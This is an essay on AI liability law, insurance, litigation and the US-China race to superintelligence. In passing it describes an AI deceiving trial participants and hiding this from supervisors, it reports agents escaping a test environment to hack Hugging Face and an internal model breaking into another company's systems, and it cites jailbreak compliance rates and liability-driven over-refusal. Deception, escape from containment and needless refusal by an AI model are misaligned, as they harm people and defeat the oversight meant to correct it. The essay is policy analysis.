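He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying such a deceptive system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Split among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation.

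In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (Weil, 2024), he gives a general formula for one victim's award, *S*:

*S* = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub> / *C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub> / *E*<sub>A</sub>)

*N* is the total expected harm for which nobody could collect compensation. *C*<sub>P</sub> is the victim's own compensation, and *C*<sub>T</sub> is the total expected harm for which courts could award compensation. *E*<sub>P</sub> measures how closely the victim's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. *E*<sub>A</sub> is the average of this measure across all injuries that courts could compensate. If every injury in the clinical trial is equally informative, the formula gives $2 billion × 1/100 × 1, or $20 million.

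Weil acknowledges that companies might work to eliminate embarrassing small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely, and the last fraction addresses this danger. The estimate of *N* must also use only what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the system. Weil suggests that specialists could base the estimate on tests of whether a model could cause particular disasters and how likely it would be to do so.

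The formula charges developers too little when near-misses are rare. If the clinical-trial failure had only a one in ten chance of happening, an award of $2 billion would cost the developer $200 million on average, a tenth of the risk it created. To cover the full risk, the court would have to award $20 billion, which many companies couldn't pay. The award has to grow as near-misses become rarer, which brings back the problem the scheme was designed to solve, damages too large to collect. Weil says the scheme would work poorly if decision-makers expect few warning accidents.

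US courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing an award on harm that never happened. He therefore thinks legislation is more likely than court decisions to allow such awards. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that they might violate the constitutional right to due process and would give companies only a vague signal about what to fix. It proposes instead that the government insure developers against the largest losses and charge each developer according to its risk.

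### Insurers as private regulators

Compulsory insurance addresses the judgment-proof problem more directly. If the $2 billion developer had to insure against the full $10 billion disaster, an insurer that charged exactly the expected loss would charge $100 million without the safeguard and $20 million with it. Spending $50 million on the safeguard would save the developer $80 million in premiums, so it would have the same incentive as a company that could pay for the whole disaster. It would also pay the premium before any accident. The law has to require the insurance because a company has no reason to insure against damages it will never have to pay.

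Weil proposes that the required cover increase with a model's dangerous capabilities and apply to training as well as release. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer to cover it, or investors to put up the money, would have to wait. The insurer would act much like a licensing agency, but with its own money at risk. The requirement would help most where a company's leaders underestimate the danger.

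*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also cites evidence from environmental liability that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. But insurers of oil wells can consult long records of past spills, and there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. An insurer that can't tell a safe laboratory from a reckless one will charge both the same premium, which gives neither a reason to improve.

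### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power, because private insurers would not cover the worst accident a reactor could have. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability and required operators to carry insurance. Today, each operator buys a private policy, and if the damages from an accident exceed its limit, every reactor operator in the country pays a share, up to a fixed amount per reactor. Beyond that, the operators owe nothing, and Congress decides whether to do more for the victims.

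*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes similar rules for AI catastrophes. Developers would be strictly liable up to a cap, and victims could claim only from them, not from other companies involved. The cap makes the risk insurable, and having a single liable party reduces lawsuits and keeps premiums down. The cap must be well above what the developer could pay alone. In the earlier example, a fully insured cap of $8 billion would make the safeguard worth buying because it would save the developer $64 million, whereas a cap of $2 billion would change nothing.

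Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to also use a shared layer for AI, in which leading developers would jointly cover damages that one of them couldn't pay. This would give competitors a financial reason to care about one another's safety. Riskier companies would owe larger shares. A formula might calculate these from computing power and AI revenue, although both are crude measures of how careful a company is.

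Weil rejects nuclear power's capped liability as a model for AI. Regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so a cap does little harm when strict safety rules accompany it. They have no such rules for arbitrarily capable AI, so Weil wants developers or their insurers to bear the largest risks in full. He is right that a cap weakens the incentive to prevent the worst outcomes, but unlimited liability does little better if the company and its insurer run out of money at the level where the cap would have been set.

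### Liability protection in return for certification

Some proposals would offer companies protection from lawsuits if they pass outside checks. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a plan from the advocacy group Fathom in which private bodies, called independent verification organisations, certify that a company meets a heightened standard of care in an area such as children's safety. Companies join voluntarily and gain protection from some liability. Fathom (2026) reports a weaker version from Connecticut, in which the state sets safety goals, the verifiers design technical tests, and a company that passes can use the result as evidence if someone sues it.

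With certification, a company knows in advance what a court will probably regard as reasonable care, and private verifiers can update their tests faster than a legislature can amend a law. But weak tests can remove the incentive to take precautions. If the verifier in the earlier example didn't require the $50 million safeguard and its certificate blocked all claims, the developer would gain nothing by paying for it. Verifiers competing for customers might also be tempted to be lenient. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect companies more than the public. Using a certificate as evidence carries less of this risk than full immunity, because a victim can still show that the tests missed something.

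### Four hard cases

In the worst case, a misaligned system would kill everyone or seize control of the courts, and no one could collect damages afterward. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* concedes that even governments would be judgment-proof in such a catastrophe. Only payments made beforehand, through premiums or damages for near-misses, could influence the developer. Setting those payments still requires someone to estimate the risk reasonably well, so liability loses much of its advantage over regulation in this case.

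Open-weight models raise a different problem, because anyone can download a copy and remove its safeguards. Their developers publish the weights, which are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists altered one of its models to build a biological weapon, but it might be difficult to prove that they used Meta's model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can record how people use it, whereas the victim of an attack involving a downloaded copy may never learn which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan notes that this gives developers an incentive to choose the riskier kind of release. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a jury can treat publishing the weights as careless. Product liability may not apply if the developer had no commercial motive for publishing them.

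Many harms will have several causes. A teenager with a history of mental illness may die by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, or a hacker may use an AI model for only part of an attack. If a developer skipped some tests and its model then caused harm, a victim suing for negligence must show that the missing tests would have prevented the harm. Courts have relaxed such requirements before, allowing claims over asbestos and the drug DES even though victims couldn't prove which manufacturer had harmed them. Ramakrishnan expects similar flexibility for AI, especially where the developer was clearly careless.

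That flexibility won't cover every way a company can contribute to harm. Weil imagines Chinese laboratories learning from a model Meta has published, and OpenAI responding to the competition by cutting corners and releasing a harmful system. No court would hold Meta liable for the harm. Liability therefore can't make a company pay for speeding up a race, even if that turns out to be the most damaging thing it does.

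The fourth case is a model that its developer uses only internally, for instance to automate AI research. Negligence law applies here, but product liability doesn't, because the company hasn't sold or distributed anything. Negligence also covers careless storage that lets a thief take a dangerous model. Ramakrishnan points out that an internally deployed model has already escaped and broken into another company's systems. In practice, though, outsiders may never hear of a failure inside a laboratory unless it injures someone. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes a thorough system of safety documentation, modelled partly on nuclear power and aviation, which would give courts records to examine.

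### Too much deterrence, or too late

Critics of strict liability fear that it would suppress useful work, because developers would pay for every misuse but collect only part of the benefit. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If its developer had to pay whenever someone misused an answer, it might train the model to refuse almost everyone, although most people would benefit from knowing. A model unusually good at teaching programming would create the same problem, because one of its students may become a hacker.

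Weil answers that the government can reward benefits separately, through grants, prizes and tax credits, without letting companies impose risks on strangers. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work, because a general subsidy leaves the developer just as keen to block the dosage question, and no agency could set a separate subsidy for every useful answer. This is a strong argument against strict liability for all AI harm, but a weaker one against a rule limited to a few extreme capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, though Ramakrishnan thinks courts would struggle to draw the line. *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (Logue, 2026) suggests asking what risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. By that test, an AI financial adviser should not be liable for every market loss, since it can't control the market and no insurer could cover everyone's losses at once.

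The opposite complaint is that liability arrives too late, because lawsuits take years and, if AI advances quickly, the first important judgment may come after the dangerous systems are in use. Weil replies that companies change their behaviour because they expect to pay damages, so legislatures should settle the rules before the first disaster. He accepts that liability won't protect a laboratory against hackers working for a powerful state, and that it starts to break down if a government takes over AI development. It also has little effect on foreign developers unless their countries agree to enforce American judgments.

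Liability can also discourage companies from looking for danger. A record of careful testing helps a company prove reasonable care, but it also shows what the company knew, and a plaintiff's lawyer can use that to seek punitive damages. Strict liability doesn't remove this problem, because evidence that a model caused harm still costs its developer money. The effect is especially worrying in AI, where the public depends on developers to discover how their own systems might fail.

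Legislatures could counter it by increasing the damages for companies that failed to investigate or disclose a harm. Ramakrishnan also suggests making directors personally liable if they never hired independent evaluators and a catastrophe occurs, so that the company's bankruptcy wouldn't protect them. He doubts that even these changes would be enough. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung gave tort law a supporting role, mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrived. Later that year, Ramakrishnan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he thought they were appearing, and he now wants laws that require developers to investigate and reduce their risks and that give independent inspectors the power to check before anyone is hurt.

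## What legislatures, courts and insurers have done about AI liability

Few of the reforms legal scholars have proposed have become law. The European Union has changed its law the most. From 9 December 2026, a company that supplies a defective AI system can be liable for injuries even without proof that it was careless. The US Congress has debated several bills but passed none, so American courts are applying older law to chatbots while the states write their own rules.

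### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024) is a directive, a type of EU law that each member state must write into its own legal code. Under it, software is a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and a company that provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. A manufacturer that designs a system able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The rules cover only products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, but a big enough update to an older system makes it a new product.

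An injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Because most of the evidence is on the developer's computers, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose it. The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that the system was probably defective, or that the defect probably caused the damage, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

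The directive also exempts a developer from liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Researchers often can't predict what a frontier model will do, so a broad reading of this defence would undo much of the rule about unexpected behaviour. Member states may remove the defence for particular kinds of product, within limits.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of personal data files. If an AI agent disabled a hospital's computers, an injured patient could sue under these rules but the hospital couldn't. Free, open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a product is liable for its defects. A developer doesn't owe less because a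 hacker exploited the flaw.

Countries are updating their laws at different speeds. Germany published its version in October and went further than its original draft by letting courts demand evidence from suppliers and regulators too, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed similar treatment of software but will probably not publish its final report until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

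### Why the AI Liability Directive failed

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, for lawsuits based on fault. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* describes the proposal's two main tools: a rebuttable presumption that would have made causation easier to prove, and a power for courts to order disclosure about high-risk AI systems.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Kroet, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*, 2025). The announcement came soon after a speech in Paris in which US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation. *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) accepts that American opposition may have played a part but points out that the proposal was already in trouble. Parliament's internal market committee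 also called the directive premature and unnecessary in May 2025, and the Commission formally withdrew it in October. The product liability rules don't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so without the directive, people who suffer either because of an AI system must rely on each country's existing law.

### Bills in Congress

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in 2025 to extend liability for AI. It would let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about a product. A developer would also be strictly liable for selling or distributing an unreasonably dangerous product, even if it had taken all possible care. Harm would include financial and reputational injury. If the developer were insolvent, the business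 using its AI could have to pay instead, which would help victims but wouldn't make the developer more careful.

Plaintiffs who allege a defective design would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative existed. That could be difficult with a frontier model if nobody knows how to make it safe. The bill makes an exception for "manifestly unreasonable" designs.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would make AI developers immune from civil suits when a doctor, lawyer or other professional uses their tool and its mistake harms a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents explaining the model's abilities, limits and intended behaviour, and it would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. The bill might persuade companies to disclose more, but professionals would pay for errors that only the developer can fix.

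PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed the bill as "introduced" in August 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Newer proposals respond to attacks by AI agents. Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by their agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Senate leaders have also discussed requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but they had published no text by mid-September.

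If Congress passes safety rules, it will have to decide whether a company that follows them can still be held liable. Under the AI LEAD Act, breaking a safety rule would make a product defective with respect to the risk the rule addresses, while following it would help the developer's case but not decide it. Amodei takes much the same view. Mynavi News reports that he would keep existing civil liability and make companies pay for harm caused by a lack of due care, even if they had complied with AI regulations. This is not a call for strict liability, but it would give developers a reason to fix dangers that regulators have missed.

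### Whether federal law should displace state law

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. In December 2025 Trump acted without Congress, creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and making states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. The Federal Trade Commission has since proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase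 State AI* (2026).

States have sometimes retreated before a court could rule. Colorado replaced its AI act in May 2026 with a law that relies mainly on notices, after xAI and the Justice Department sued. In Utah, a bill requiring public safety plans and incident reports died after the White House told a state senator that it was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Connecticut, however, passed a broad AI law over industry objections. California's SB 53 and a similar New York law require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These disclosure laws don't compensate anyone, but the records they produce could help a plaintiff show what a developer knew.

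Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argues for one national standard because state laws contradict themselves and one another. Some states require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do it. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, answers that a proposed three-year freeze on state rules would be "a lifetime in AI". Keith (2026) describes their debate in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

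The original version of the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, would have barred states from adding their own requirements on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November one of its two sponsors proposed a *floor* instead, which would allow stricter state laws. Amodei also wants a floor, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that this puts him at odds with the administration. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trump can still veto what they pass.

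The most important question for liability is whether Congress overrides only state regulations or state tort law too. The FRONTIER Act would preserve laws that apply to everyone, so it should still allow ordinary lawsuits. A broader bill that blocked state claims without creating a federal right to sue would leave some victims with no remedy.

### Chatbots in court

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to the company's chatbots, which play fictional characters. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court in Florida, allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. A judge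 deciding whether to dismiss a case must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Garcia did not yet have to prove that the app caused her son's death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

The parents of a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide, and claimed both product liability and negligence. OpenAI disputed causation in its formal answer that November, saying that Adam had had suicidal thoughts long before using ChatGPT, had got around its safeguards, and had received more than 100 messages urging him to seek help. Even if a court treats a chatbot as a product, the family in a case like this still has to show that a safer design would have made a difference.

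State governments have started asking courts to restrict AI development as well as impose financial penalties. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to children, then asked the judge in September to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. In October, eight more states sued over ChatGPT's alleged role in self-harm and violence. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that these are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

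### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They are asking for a court-ordered halt that would forbid the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current one (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

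The nonprofits rely on a California law against unfair business practices, which doesn't allow private plaintiffs to collect damages. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and endangering other people's computer systems, and they cite the companies' own warnings about catastrophe. They also cite another California law that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

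To win damages, a plaintiff must show that someone was injured and how much money is owed. A court can issue an injunction before anyone is injured, and the order would bind even a company too poor to pay for a disaster. But the court would have to decide whether a danger that experts dispute justifies stopping an industry, a question judges usually leave to legislatures. The advocacy groups suing to freeze new AI models must also show that the companies have already caused them a loss. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when a medical association sued the insurer Aetna, though that case concerned an existing company policy rather than a future catastrophe.

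### What insurers exclude and cover

In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability cover. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for almost any use of AI. Other companies sell separate policies for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI system performs worse than it should.

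These policies suit a bank whose model misjudges loans, since the insurer can test the model and estimate the loss. They don't create a market in catastrophe cover. Athrappully reports that in a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Companies list risks broadly in such filings to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning isn't a careful estimate, but it is consistent with how insurers have behaved. When insurers exclude a risk, a developer also has no premium to lower by becoming safer.

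### Evidence on deterring a catastrophe

Companies have changed their chatbots since families began suing. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and in November 2025 Character Technologies stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its characters. Politicians and journalists were pressing for the same changes, so they can't be credited to the lawsuits alone. In these cases, though, the victims were known, the harm was visible and the remedy was inexpensive.

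The evidence on frontier development is much weaker. After Florida asked for its order, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models, but its agents had recently attacked outside computer systems, which was reason enough to pause on its own. The pause has since ended.

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Weil's scheme would let a court add punitive damages for the larger danger that such a near-miss reveals. The EU directive would give Hugging Face no claim, because it is a company. The AI LEAD Act also appears to give it no claim of its own, because only individuals and state and federal attorneys general can sue under it. Neither measure would require OpenAI to carry insurance against a worse incident.

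## The case for reaching superintelligence first

A lawsuit in California does nothing to slow a laboratory in Beijing. For supporters of the race strategy, that is the trouble with any restraint one country adopts alone. Their argument has five premises:

1. Developers can build superintelligence soon.
2. The first country to build it gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. If the leading country held back, a rival would build it.
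4. The rival's victory would be worse than the leader's.
5. The leader can keep both its lead and control of the system.

The argument depends on all five. A country doesn't need to come first if the advantage isn't decisive, and there is no point in doing so if nobody can control the system.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defended every step of this argument in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares superintelligence to the atomic bomb and argues that the United States must win. That October, Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies obtain the strongest AI, use it to secure military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that support the coalition.

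A month later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI) its leading recommendation. The Commission defined AGI as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". That describes superintelligence, whereas many people use AGI to mean AI that matches human workers. The Commission asked Congress to fund AI and data-centre companies through multiyear contracts and to give their supplies a "DX" rating, which puts orders for them ahead of others. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

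### Racing for markets and racing for superintelligence

Most official American talk of a race is less specific. The White House's summary of its plan for "global dominance" lists faster innovation, more infrastructure, and diplomacy that includes exporting American AI to allies. It says that economic growth ultimately comes from the uses of technology, and it doesn't mention superintelligence. A country that falls behind in that kind of contest can catch up later.

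Other statements could refer to either race. The Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that Trump told reporters in September, "Whoever wins AI wins". The US government now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so even a promise to win the super intelligence race might refer to chip sales.

A government's policies are a better indication of its aims than its slogans. David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, said the United States was so little ahead of China that "every month counts". But 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* points out that Sacks also pushed to loosen restrictions on foreign sales by the chipmaker Nvidia. That suits a government that wants market share much better than one trying to keep superintelligence from a rival. The difference matters because a short delay in an economic race means losing some sales, and avoiding that loss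 would hardly justify a serious risk of catastrophe.

### Whether superintelligence is near

Aschenbrenner expected AGI as early as 2027, according to Lawfare. By AGI he meant AI that does complex knowledge work at least as well as people. It would then take over AI research and produce superintelligence about a year later, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*. Amodei (2025) predicted in the *Wall Street Journal* that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields of science and engineering. In *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic expects transformative AI to arrive by 2028.

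Aschenbrenner, like Amodei, had a financial interest in being believed, since he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the forecast. But progress since then has been fast. In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI was superhuman at many aspects of software development, where its abilities were doubling every seven months, and of cybersecurity, where they were doubling every five. They found support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but were less sure how much this would speed up capabilities.

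It is still doubtful whether progress on well-specified tasks will carry over to research judgement, where the agents in Kapoor and Narayanan's trial did badly. A government can't safely assume that superintelligence is far away, or treat 2027 or 2028 as a deadline that justifies skipping precautions.

### Whether the first to build it could dominate

Aschenbrenner's main illustration is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's army was the world's fourth largest and had time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and, by his figures, 20,000 to 50,000 people.

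He thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the old pace, a country would need a lead of two to three years to reproduce the technology gap of the Gulf War. A seven-month lead, roughly the gap between American and Chinese models today, would be worth about six years of military technology. That is a useful advantage, but armies have beaten opponents who had newer weapons.

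Aschenbrenner argues that if AI research accelerates sharply, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. Superhuman hacking might then disable a rival's forces before anyone had to build a new weapon. He thinks that, given a couple of years, the leader could even destroy a rival's nuclear arsenal without suffering significant casualties. It would use better sensors to find submarines, tiny drones to sabotage launchers and thousands of interceptors to stop the remaining missiles.

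All of this is conjecture, and the nuclear part would have to work almost perfectly, since a rival needs only a few surviving warheads to destroy several cities. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that a higher benchmark score doesn't by itself produce drones. Someone has to mine the minerals, make the parts and train the units, and China might be better at that. He asks which capability a country leads in, how long the lead would last, and whether the other side has a countermeasure.

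Anthropic replies that a regime could deploy some new abilities within weeks, such as finding software flaws or coordinating swarms of drones. That seems right for cyberattacks and for drones that already exist. But the company also says that the word "race" wrongly implies a finish line, and it expects an ongoing contest for advantage. If so, the second country to build superintelligence loses influence but may keep its independence, and there is less reason to accept large risks to be first.

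### What China is aiming for

In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to mobilise once it understood what AGI would mean for national power, though he didn't claim that China was already racing to superintelligence. He thought a mobilised China could build power stations and data centres faster than the United States and steal the algorithms it lacked.

Chinese policy mostly promotes the use of AI. Chan, a specialist who testified to a House committee in April 2026, said that the national AI plan of 2017 and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative aim to put AI into manufacturing, healthcare, scientific research, education and government services. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China works to catch up in chip production and relies on its strength in applications. Even the Commission's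 summary lists AI alongside aviation, batteries and robotics as industries Beijing wants to dominate. This is evidence of ambitious industrial policy, but not of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence behind the Commission's recommendation "threadbare".

Chinese companies do compete at the frontier, however, and Chan noted that the country's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates a September 2026 blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Liu expected AI to match his specialised programming within a year. He disliked the prospect but saw "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies would build the same models anyway. American developers justify their work in much the same way.

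Even if China wants superintelligence, it would not necessarily get there alone. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba planned to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, while Microsoft's capital spending on AI was about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Aschenbrenner thought China could make enough chips of its own within a few years. So far this looks too pessimistic about the American position. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Aschenbrenner was more accurate about copying.

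ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. They can train their models on the answers of stronger American models (distillation), learn which methods worked, and buy training data that has become cheaper since American companies first paid for it. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones. This should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead, but distillation closes roughly half of that gap.

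If American companies stopped producing better models, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would probably slow down too, though they wouldn't necessarily stop. A rival could plausibly build superintelligence eventually, but "if we don't, they will" leaves out how much sooner they would do it with American models to copy.

### Why a Chinese victory might be worse

Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order or join a revolt. Situational Awareness argues that a single leader could replace them with obedient machines and keep a regime in power forever. Anthropic makes the same argument and points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition and biometric data for repression on a scale that people alone couldn't achieve. Aschenbrenner says his case doesn't depend on American values being correct. He doesn't know which values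 are correct, so he wants a society that can experiment and fix its mistakes, which a permanent dictatorship would prevent.

This argument is strong for people living under the Communist Party but weaker for everyone else, because a government can oppress its own people without trying to rule others. Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know the Party's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone, but he thinks the stakes are too high to count on that. In a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei agrees with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", and says China would be able to dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard replies that Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it.

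Safety is another argument for the United States getting there first. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, told a House committee that the United States could manage the risks of misbehaving AI at home but not in China. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When US government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

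Those figures show weaker protection against misuse, but they provide little evidence about who could control a superintelligence, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company. Bauschard points out that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control, yet assumes when writing about China that the same systems will obey whichever state owns them.

People outside the United States may also reject the premise. Liu wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as bad as Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. The comparison is offensive, but it shows how an American victory can look to someone in a Chinese laboratory. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) raises a more general worry from India that if the United States and China set the rules between them, other countries could have little say, whoever is ahead.

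### How many months the United States has

| Estimated American lead | Whose estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 6.5 months | 80,000 Hours | Scores across dozens of tests |
| About 7 months | Epoch AI, in ChinaTalk | Average gap between publicly released models |
| About 9 months | ChinaTalk | Epoch's figure plus two months for models American companies haven't released |
| 6 to 9 months | Sacks, in 80,000 Hours | Public statement |
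| 6 to 12 months at most | Amodei, as Freedom Bunker reported | His own judgement |
| "Several months or more" | Chan | Industry benchmarks |

These estimates agree fairly well, though some probably rely on the same tests. They describe general-purpose models and could be wrong about a particular ability, such as hacking. The most important uncertainty is how far unreleased models have advanced, because those models would carry out recursive self-improvement.

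Anthropic's goal is a lead over China of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which it thinks may be possible if the United States acts against chip smuggling and distillation. In the bad scenario in its paper, Chinese models in 2028 are "only a few months behind", which is close to the current gap.

### Whether a leader would spend its lead on safety

Aschenbrenner thinks aligning superintelligence will be difficult but probably achievable, and he doesn't want to reach it as fast as possible regardless of danger. He wants a lead large enough to "cash in", for instance by stopping for six months in the middle of automated AI research to check that the systems are safe. That pause would leave 18 months of a two-year lead, but only one month of today's seven-month lead.

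Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment work, but the United States does not have that much time. He accepts that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. If alignment takes decades, no proposed lead would be long enough.

Delaying releases may shrink the American lead by less than the length of the delay. Suppose copying American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months of testing. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers would then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap between the best models might hardly change. Limiting the computing power American companies use for research would reduce their lead, but probably not eliminate it. These estimates are rough, and they wouldn't hold if someone stole model weights, since a thief doesn't have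 to wait for a release.

A lead of several months doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it to slow down. The lead over China belongs to the American industry as a whole, and a company that slows down alone falls behind its American competitors first. Anthropic's announced delay of at least six weeks, about a fifth of a seven-month lead, shows that a leading company will give up some time voluntarily. A longer pause would probably need an authority that could bind all the companies and had accepted before the crisis that a warning sign would be a reason to stop.

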